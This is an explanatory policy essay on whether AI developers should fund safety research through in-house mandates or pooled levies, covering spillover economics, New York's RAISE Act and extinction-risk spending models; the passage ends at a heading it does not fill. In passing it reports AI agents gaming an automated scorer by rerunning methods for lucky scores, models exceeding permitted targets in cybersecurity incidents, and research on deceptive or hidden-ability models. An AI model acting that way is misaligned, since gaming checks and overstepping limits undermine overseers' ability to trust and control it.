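# Pooled safety levies or in-house spending mandates: how AI developers could be made to pay for safety research

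## What is the difference between requiring safety spending and levying for it?

AI safety research studies how to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, for instance by detecting deception in a model or keeping it from helping someone build a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do some of this research themselves and decide how much to spend on it. A government that wants them to pay for more has two basic options. An in-house mandate legally requires a developer to spend a minimum share of its money or computing power on safety work that it directs itself. A levy is a compulsory payment that a government, or a body acting under law, collects from developers and can use to fund safety research directed by someone else.

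Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and development, and the law sets its contribution to safety research at 1% of that, or $100 million.

Under an in-house mandate, the company keeps the $100 million and counts its safety team's salaries, and the cost of the chips they use, toward the obligation. Its research managers decide what the team studies, and its executives and lawyers decide whether anyone outside sees the results. Once a year the developer reports what it spent, and a regulator has to judge whether the money really went to safety, which is difficult because one experiment can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Proposals of this kind differ in size and in unit. In 2023 a group of prominent researchers asked companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use, as Insurance Journal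 reported. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out a safety compute floor, a minimum share of a developer's computing power that must go to safety research.

Under a levy, the developer pays the $100 million to a public collector and has no further claim on it. (A real levy might be based on revenue, computing power or investment.) Other developers pay too, and the money goes into a pooled fund, which someone other than the payers awards. The fund's managers invite proposals and choose among them. Most of the money goes to outside researchers, meaning people who do safety research or testing in universities, non-profits, public institutes or firms that do not build frontier models. If they publish, the developer and its competitors have the same access to their papers. People can still disagree about what counts as safety research, but the fund's managers can settle the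 question before awarding the money.

A levy transfers money but leaves the model with the developer, so even a well-funded university team may have no way to examine it before release. The money could also be diverted from safety research unless the legislature earmarks it, which means reserving it by law for a stated use. The New York Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, draws its whole budget from assessments, which are charges on the companies it supervises. The state has also redirected some of that revenue to other programmes, including firefighter training and newborn health screening. A research fund without a firm earmark would risk losing money in the same way.

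### Who pays, who chooses, who works, who publishes

Four decisions separate the possible arrangements, and a legislature can make each of them more or less on its own.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the projects | Who does the work | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house mandate | Each developer, by law | The developer | Its own staff, or contractors it picks | The developer decides, unless the law requires publication |
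| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers that opt in, sometimes with philanthropists | The fund's managers, on terms the donors accept | Outside researchers | The researchers, within the grant terms |
| Compulsory levy with an independent fund | Every developer that meets a legal test | The fund's board | Outside researchers | The researchers, within the fund's rules |
| Levy paid to a public institute | Every developer that meets a legal test | The institute, or the ministry above it | Mainly the institute's own staff | The institute, within government secrecy rules |
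| General taxation | Taxpayers at large | The legislature and its agencies | Public institutes and grant-holders | Whoever the agency's rules allow |

A voluntary pooled fund already exists. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The fund combines company and philanthropic money, and the Meridian Institute at first ran it independently. Koivula and Tlaie want developers to build on it with an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the people who test their models. A developer can therefore let someone else choose the projects it funds without a law requiring it. But a voluntary fund can't make a developer join or stop a member from cutting its contribution in a bad year.

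General taxation falls on different people than a levy on AI developers would. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax, while about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If Congress funded safety research from that revenue, wage earners would pay most of the cost and these three developers would pay very little.

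The categories can also overlap. Under the AI Futures Project's scheme, a developer could meet its compute floor by donating computing power to outside non-profits, so the company would keep the duty but others would do the work. A spend-or-pay rule goes further by setting a spending target and making the company pay any shortfall into a pooled fund.

Taking control of the spending away from the payer creates its own problems. A fund or institute may be captured, meaning that a public or independent body is steered towards the interests of those it oversees or who pay it. Outside researchers may lack absorptive capacity, the ability to turn additional money into good research; a group of six people cannot sensibly spend $100 million next year. And a university's finding changes nothing in a product unless the developer has uptake capacity, the ability to understand and apply research done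 elsewhere. The in-house mandate largely avoids these problems, but if the developer keeps its results to itself, the research produces little spillover, the benefit to people other than the one who paid for it.

### The comparison with banks

An in-house safety mandate is similar to a capital requirement for banks. Bank capital is the funding that comes from a bank's owners, mainly share capital and retained profits, rather than from deposits or borrowing. Regulators set a minimum based on the riskiness of the bank's assets, but the bank's managers decide how to lend and invest the money, as they do with its other funding. When loans go bad, the owners' stake absorbs the losses first, and depositors lose nothing until it runs out. A safety mandate also sets a legal minimum and leaves the company in control of the money, and the spending is meant to protect first against the company's own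 failure. However, a dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss, whereas nobody can tell from $100 million of safety spending how much safer a model has become.

Banks pay deposit insurance premiums into a common fund, which repays depositors up to a legal limit when a member bank fails. A bank that never fails receives no payout, but it still benefits because depositors across the system have less reason to panic. A levy for safety research is similar in that each developer pays and the benefit spreads across the industry and the public. But deposit insurance pays out after a failure, to people already identified by law. A research fund has to pay out beforehand, and its managers must choose between applicants by judging what will turn out to matter, which leaves far more room for error and influence. Most rich countries require banks both to hold capital and to pay for deposit insurance,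 because the two serve different purposes, and a government could likewise require AI developers both to spend on safety in-house and to pay a levy.

### Research and evaluation

"Safety work" covers two activities that need money for different reasons. Research produces knowledge, such as a method for telling whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Once the method is public, anyone can use it on any model. Evaluation checks one company's product. An evaluator, an organisation that tests or audits a developer's models or safety practices, applies the method to a particular model and reports whether it passes.

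A bad evaluation result can delay a release and cost the developer a lot of money, so an evaluator who depends on that developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie list ways this can happen: an evaluator may rely on regular contracts from one company, hold its shares, or hope for a job there later. They cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill under which independent evaluators, working under the Commerce Department, would determine whether the conditions for halting a model exist. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, developers could end up paying those evaluators' salaries, though this detail deserves some caution because Truthout writes as a critic and relies on Politico's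 account of a leaked proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, testing by government staff could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

A company that sponsors research influences it mainly by choosing the questions and deciding whether to publish. It will rarely pay for a study of whether its whole approach is unsafe. It has less influence over the findings if the paper is published with its code and data, because rivals and academics can then repeat the experiment. Outsiders can seldom repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model, so a developer's test report on its own product cannot earn trust in the way its published research can. An in-house mandate is therefore better suited to producing research than to judging whether the developer's own models are safe.

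A legislature drafting either instrument would also have to distinguish routine testing from research. A mandate that counted routine pre-release testing as safety spending might produce no new research, because developers already do such testing. A levy that funded both testing and research from one pot would face pressure to put testing first, because testing has to be done before each release, while research usually has no deadline.

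### The law as of December 2026

No American jurisdiction appears to have enacted an in-house spending mandate for AI safety or a levy that pays for AI safety research. New York State has enacted a levy on frontier developers, but it pays for oversight. Other countries' laws would need a separate check.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the charge. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the cost of administering the Act. The state's financial regulator divides that cost among them pro rata. This wording comes from the Assembly's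 bill, A. 9449. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Senate's, S8828, but the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from late in the year, also has large developers budgeting for assessment payments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

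In banking terms, this charge is a supervisory fee, not capital or deposit insurance. New York already charges banks and insurers such fees to fund their regulator. The sums are probably small. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and staff. If the assessments recovered all of that equally from five companies, each would pay about $2 million, or about 0.4% of the revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

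New York is also building a public research body, but the Act does not direct the proceeds of the state's compulsory charge on developers to it. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, began with $30 million from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY (2026), the state university system. At its launch in November 2026, Hochul said that 80 researchers would test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Even with this funding, the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

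The other state laws regulate conduct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Complying costs money, and an audit requirement in particular forces a developer to buy evaluation. But these laws don't require developers to spend a given amount, so a company can meet them cheaply. The registration scheme to which New York attached its charge is one of the differences between its law and California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

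The leading bills in Congress take the same approach. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. The bill grew out of a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft would give $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. This seems to fit the general taxation row of the table, because public money would fund a public institute.

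Many proposals would tax AI companies, but their sponsors want to spend the money on things other than safety research. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund is the closest in form to a safety levy, since it would tax the industry to supply a dedicated fund. It would draw on technology companies' profits to address job losses, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) describes an excise tax proposed by Senator Ron Wyden, with part of the revenue going to displaced workers, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. Ramzanali's list of 34 possible taxes ranges from water fees for data centres to a tax on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and none of its headings mentions safety research.

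## Why might developers underfund safety research that benefits everyone?

Developers already fund some safety research by choice. The economic case for making them fund more rests on spillovers, the benefits that go to others. A company that funds a discovery pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for society. It also has a reason to wait for another company to pay, which economists call free-riding.

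Arrow (1962) set out the classic version of the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they see it, and by then they have no need to pay. The first buyer can also copy it for almost nothing. Patents only partly help, because no workable patent law could charge an inventor who learns that one metal resists heat and decides to test similar metals. Arrow concluded that private companies would invest too little in research because it is risky, they can keep only some of its value, and a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research.

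A company can prevent spillovers by keeping its results secret, but Arrow saw a problem with that too, because other people who could use the information go without it.

AI safety research fits Arrow's description in part. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that safety research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which economists find spread between companies more readily than other assets do. Some of the work only improves established techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers that they rate highly. Developers have refined RLHF extensively. Trout suspects that they undersupply exploratory work, such as a search for new kinds of AI system with mathematical guarantees of safety, because it has large upfront costs and competitors could copy the results.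 He admits that the evidence from other industries is thin. Farber and Martin found in 1986 that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted them.

Developers do have one reason to want their rivals to be safe. Trout recounts that after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants realised they were "hostages of each other", because a disaster at one would turn the public against all of them. They set up a body to police safety across the industry. But a company can also free-ride on a shared reputation, and the nuclear companies organised only after the accident.

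### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a developer spends r billion dollars on one kind of safety research, and the research is worth 2A√r billion dollars to society, where A measures how productive the research is. The square root means that returns diminish, so quadrupling the spending only doubles the value.

Suppose that after r dollars have been spent on safety research, an extra dollar produces A/√r dollars of value, where A is a constant. Society does best when the last dollar spent produces one dollar of value, which happens at r = A². A developer that captures a share s of the value earns sA/√r on an extra dollar, so it stops at r = s²A², which is s² times the social optimum. A developer that captures half the value therefore spends a quarter of the optimum, and one that captures 20% spends 4%.

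Let A equal 1, so that the best amount is $1 billion. The developer that captures 20% of the benefit spends $40 million. Now suppose there are five such developers. Together they receive the whole benefit and would gain from spending $1 billion. But each wants to add money only while the total is below $40 million, no matter who has paid it. The five therefore spend $40 million between them, not $200 million, and some may pay nothing.

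An in-house mandate looks like an obvious remedy. Suppose the law makes a single developer spend $1 billion on safety research and lets it choose the projects. Two kinds of research are equally valuable to society, but the developer captures 80% of the value of one and 20% of the other. The first might make its models follow instructions more reliably, and the second might be a test for deception that every developer can use. To get the most for itself, the developer moves money between them until the last dollar earns the same on each:

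0.8/√r₁ = 0.2/√r₂, so r₁ = 16r₂.

It puts about $941 million into the first kind of research and $59 million into the kind with widely shared benefits, a ratio of 16 to 1. An even split would be best for society.

Without any law, the same developer would have spent $640 million on the research it prefers and $40 million on the rest, also a ratio of 16 to 1. The mandate makes it spend $320 million more, but all except $19 million of the increase goes to the research it already preferred. A mandate can therefore correct how much a company spends without correcting which research it funds. A tax credit that let the company choose its projects would have the same weakness.

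| Arrangement | Research the developer mostly captures | Widely shared research | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $640 million | $40 million | $2.00 billion |
| $1 billion mandate, developer chooses | $941 million | $59 million | $2.43 billion |
| $1 billion, split evenly | $500 million | $500 million | $2.83 billion |
| $320 million levy, spent on shared research | $640 million | $320 million | $2.73 billion |

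In the last row, the government collects the extra $320 million as a levy, and a fund spends it all on research whose benefits are widely shared. The developer then stops spending its own $40 million on that research, because the fund has already paid for more than the developer would have wanted. Even after this loss, the levy produces more value than the mandate. But if half the fund's money went to worthless projects, the total value would fall to $2.40 billion, about the same as under the mandate.

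Nobody has measured what share of the value developers capture from different kinds of safety research, and the size of the funding gaps depends on those shares. The distinction between how much research is funded and which kinds are funded is older than the debate about AI. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, wrote that underinvestment in industrial research can mean either the wrong amount or a poor mix.

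### Would insurers pay instead?

An insurer that covers several developers gains when any of them becomes safer, so it can capture benefits that would spill over from a single company to others. American car insurers already do something similar by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes.

Trout wants governments to require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. Part of their premiums could pay for joint safety research, so the scheme would resemble a levy with a pooled fund. He thinks it would help research on tests for dangerous capabilities and on ways to control AI agents that might be untrustworthy.

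However, an insurer gains from research only when it reduces the claims the insurer has to pay. Trout therefore doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI systems that are unrelated to the products their customers sell now. He writes that public grants remain essential for exploratory work. This concession is somewhat more credible because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, although he says the company did not fund the article. He also doubts that such an insurer would appear without a legal requirement, since cooperation like the car insurers' is rare.

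### Safety research that pays for itself

Much safety work makes a product better, so developers have good commercial reasons to do it. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of models to present false claims as facts. Banks and other cautious customers hesitate to rely on a model that invents things, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that RLHF began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful. They list two incentives besides usefulness: a good safety record attracts staff and customers, and some research helps a company comply with regulation.

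Trout argues that companies have little commercial incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing an event that may never happen gives them little advantage over their competitors this year. He cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority. The survey is evidence of researchers' opinions and doesn't show what an extra dollar of funding would achieve.

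Developers' published papers allow a better test, though still a rough one. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback, the area closest to making a chatbot useful, accounted for 39% of them. They found no papers on risks from interactions between AI systems, and none on controlling a model that might be working against its developer. They expected three areas to progress slowly without outside money: interactions between systems, designs that are safe from the start, and small, deliberate demonstrations of misbehaviour for testing safety methods.

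This fits the spillover argument so far, but 24% of the papers were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which has a less obvious link to sales. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risks was part of why all three companies were founded. A model in which developers care only about profit will therefore underestimate their spending on safety research, at least while those motives survive commercial pressure.

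In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, which made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the universities. These figures count against the claim that developers simply neglect safety research.

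The companies lagged further behind the universities in some subjects than in others. Overall, the universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper. On hallucinations and other factual or coding errors, where Trout expects commercial rewards, the companies published 24 papers to the universities' 28. On misinformation and related abuses such as spam and phishing, they published 8 to the universities' 53. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies did more research where they could capture more of its value. However, the counts are small and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. The gap was also almost as wide for medical uses of AI, which might reflect the expertise of medical schools more than any weakness in companies' incentives.

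Strauss and colleagues think that companies have concentrated on testing and aligning models before release, partly out of concern about human extinction, and have neglected the harm that products do once people use them. Trout, by contrast, thinks that companies give plenty of attention to ordinary product failures and too little to catastrophes. Both could be partly right, because much of the harm from both misinformation and catastrophes falls on people who are not the developer's customers.

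Developers also keep some of their research private. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication of AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that competition was one reason. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily, while the shares at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had risen slightly. The author acknowledges that Anthropic may have begun to publish more about its products. The author also knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who report growing difficulty getting resources or permission to publish.

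Paper counts miss unpublished work, so they can't show how much a company spends on safety research. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) tried counting people instead, and gave a rough estimate that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Publication is still close to the right measure of spillovers, because outsiders can seldom use research that a company keeps secret.

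Developers also contribute to work that others lead. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count of safety papers that runs into 2026, found that Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 papers, although the company led only 42. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains safety researchers, led 48, the most of any organisation. If a levy made developers less willing to lend staff to outside projects, it could reduce existing spillovers.

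### A fund can choose badly too

Arrow thought that the government, or another body that doesn't have to make a profit, would need to finance research. He did not assume that it would do this well, and cited the economist Charles Hitch's argument that governments avoid risky projects and centralise too much. Arrow's own reasoning supported funding many lines of research at the start, when nobody knows which will work, and dropping the weaker ones as results come in.

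A fund that waits for proposals may also mostly support topics that are already popular. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked the subjects of safety papers from inside and outside companies. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% of papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60% over the same period, as researchers turned to the large language models that companies were releasing. Some of this shift was surely sensible, and a smaller share of a growing field can still mean more papers. But outside researchers' choice of topics also seems to follow the industry's products, so a fund that wanted more exploratory work would probably have to request it specifically.

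### How much should society spend?

Arrow's argument implies that companies spend too little on research, but it doesn't give a figure for the right amount. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to estimate what society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3% gave up about 4% of GDP.

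In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction that arrives once, at the end of a fixed period. If x is the amount spent, with the population scaled to one, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption today is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys. This gives a simple rule. The share of income that goes to reducing the risk, divided by the share that goes to consumption, should equal the product of three numbers:

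- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
- the size of the risk
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones first applies the rule with cautious values. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times average annual consumption. With a 1% risk that falls by 0.01% for each 1% increase in spending, the rule gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

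His full baseline gives a much larger answer. It assumes a 1% risk at the end of ten years and that spending could remove up to half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP. None of these results counts future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

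Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, which happens when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. By his approximation, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of expected life in the baseline, but only about 30 cents' worth if the initial risk is 0.1%.

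The model's weakest input is how well spending works. Jones has no data on how much risk a given sum would remove, and his simulations give equal odds to everything from no effect to almost complete success. His figures also cover every way of reducing the risk, not only research. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than safety researchers could sensibly spend at present. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is. The model is less useful for setting the rate of a levy than for showing that a large budget could be reasonable even without counting benefits to distant generations.

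A developer's own judgement is a poor guide to how much to spend on safety research, because a lower extinction risk benefits everyone alive, and the company's owners and customers are a small part of that total. Jones writes that AI laboratories' actions have huge effects on others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He ends by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

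In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines whether extra computing power for safety research should come from serving customers or from the work that makes models more capable. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows development. Slower development gives safety researchers more time but also delays better products and prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's baseline scenario, it is better to take the computing power from customers if what capability research eventually frees can go straight to serving them. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. The scenario rests on judgements about risk, not measurements. A general tax on chips would leave each developer to decide which use to cut, because it would raise the cost of both.

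## What can in-house safety research do that outside research cannot?

Unlike most outside researchers, a developer's own staff can examine a model before its release. They also have more computing power, can apply findings to the product quickly, and can keep dangerous findings secret. These advantages are the case for an in-house mandate. That case is weaker where a government could give outsiders the same advantages, or where companies have them but don't use them.

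### Models, training runs and incident records

A developer trains a model on a huge quantity of text, then trains it further to shape its behaviour, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. Customers normally use only the finished model. They can't see its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, unless the developer publishes them, and they can't go back to an earlier checkpoint to find out when a fault appeared.

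This history helped Anthropic investigate cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that one fault, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in its production models over time. It suspects that changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, caused the improvement. An outsider with only the released models might have measured the decline but could not have traced it to training tasks that only Anthropic could see.

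The investigation also shows the limits of inside access. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its access has since helped it add tests for the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond the permitted targets.

Governments could also give outsiders more access. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that regulators should make developers admit external auditors from the start of a model's development. The auditors would work on site, examine the model's internals and be able to train it further. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has already had access to Anthropic's systems similar to an employee's, according to the AI Futures Project.

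It is harder to imagine a law that lets a university team change a commercial training run to try out an idea. Each extra person who can copy the weights also makes theft more likely. Access therefore seems a strong argument for in-house research when the work has to alter how a frontier model is trained, and a weaker one when the work only has to examine the model.

### Computing power and automated researchers

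An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives some idea of what a developer's models and chips add to safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model departs from what its developer intends, and had AI agents do the research. The failures included deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

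For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the new model on several public tests, and the agent tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

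According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, together covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven.

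That comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. Each agent result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas than the volunteers did. The check on general abilities was also loose, since a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. All ten reported methods made the model somewhat worse at following detailed instructions.

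These experiments are good evidence that frontier models can help with safety research, but they did not have to be run inside Anthropic, and a university could run them with a modest grant. The agents used a model that outsiders can rent and trained models that anyone can download, and Anthropic has published the software. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $1,000, before the cost of the GPUs and of the other AI systems that supervised them.

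One further experiment did depend on inside access. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training, and asked Sonnet to fix all ten failures together. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

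Outsiders could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's unfinished model. It suggests that a developer could test cheap alignment methods on each new model while there is still time to change it. But this is a single early result, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also relied on Claude models at almost every stage. In the main experiments, Claude proposed the methods, checked them for cheating and acted as the auditor in simulated conversations. The checks caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. Independent researchers would be well placed to find out whether the checks missed any cheating.

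Computing power will probably matter more as failures get harder to study. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. Half an hour on one GPU would then be far too little. A developer with a large stock of chips would have a clear advantage over a university, unless a fund paid for computing power as well as salaries.

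### Putting research to use

When a university team publishes a better safety technique, somebody at the developer has to notice the paper, judge whether the technique would work on a much larger model, and fit it into a training process that the authors have never seen. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company can do this only if it already knows a good deal about the subject, and that it acquires much of this knowledge by doing research of its own. A company's research budget therefore buys uptake capacity as well as discoveries. (Cohen and Levinthal called this absorptive capacity, not to be confused with outside researchers' absorptive capacity for grants.)

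Cohen and Levinthal's argument qualifies Arrow's view that information costs almost nothing to copy. If a company needs expertise to use a competitor's discovery, it has to pay for some research before it can free-ride. In data on American manufacturers, the two found signs that companies take this into account. The companies' research spending seemed to depend both on how hard it was to learn from outside knowledge and on how much of their own knowledge they could protect.

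A levy that led developers to close their safety teams could produce good papers that nobody at the developers was able to use. This is a reason to keep some research in-house, but it doesn't show how much is needed. Even without a safety team, a developer's machine-learning staff could presumably understand most new training techniques. A company may also ignore a technique it understands because using it would make the product slower or more expensive, and more in-house research would do little to change that.

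AI agents may also make outside research easier to use. Most of the methods in the Anthropic study were versions of published ones; on sycophancy, 98% of the proposals followed a single earlier technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the opening literature review from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. They treat this as suggestive because they ran each version only once. But if agents can find, adapt and test published methods for a few dollars an hour, developers will have less reason to claim that only their own research is practical to apply.

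In-house teams can act on their findings faster than outside researchers can. Anthropic could turn what it learned from the cybersecurity incidents into new tests for its next models without first publishing a paper or persuading another organisation to act on it. Speed is particularly valuable when a fault is already affecting customers.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Bengio and colleagues want tests of whether models can break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. A tester has to try to get such help from the model and record which attempts succeed, so a complete report could serve as a manual for misuse. Publishing a safety test's questions can also spoil the test, because a developer could train later models on the answers. A company has an advantage here because it already keeps its models and commercial plans secret.

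However, a government institute can also keep secrets, and a company has other reasons for secrecy. When it withholds a result, outsiders can't tell whether the result was dangerous or merely embarrassing. The fall in publication that Strauss and colleagues found is ambiguous in the same way.

OpenAI went further and restricted what its staff could say after they left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the restriction existed. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied that he had not known about the provision on shares, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork.

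OpenAI later told a group of senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, with some exceptions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. The agreements would have given an employee who knew of a suppressed safety finding a strong financial reason to keep quiet, though none of this proves that OpenAI suppressed one.

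### One-third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues also made the best-known proposal for how much to spend. They called on "major tech companies and public funders" to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research and development, a third would be about $3.3 billion. They released the paper in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a Nobel laureate co-wrote it, as Insurance Journal noted.

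The proposal does not specify who should do the research, so a company could spend its third on its own staff or on grants to universities, although the proposal can be mistaken for an in-house mandate. The same target would apply to public funders. Bengio and colleagues call on companies to meet the spending target but do not propose a law requiring it, though they want laws on several other subjects, such as incident reporting and auditors' access.

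The paper doesn't explain in detail why a third of the budget should go to safety. It notes that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and it describes the proposed share as comparable to spending on capabilities. The two would be equal only if capabilities also got a third and the rest went to something else. The figure is better read as a demand for a large change than as an estimate of how much is needed.

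The list of eligible research is also broad. Besides studying what happens inside models and testing whether they have dangerous capabilities, it includes making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations and reducing bias, which developers often have commercial reasons to do anyway. If a legislature copied the list into a mandate, a company could meet part of the one-third requirement by reclassifying existing work.

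### OpenAI's 20% pledge

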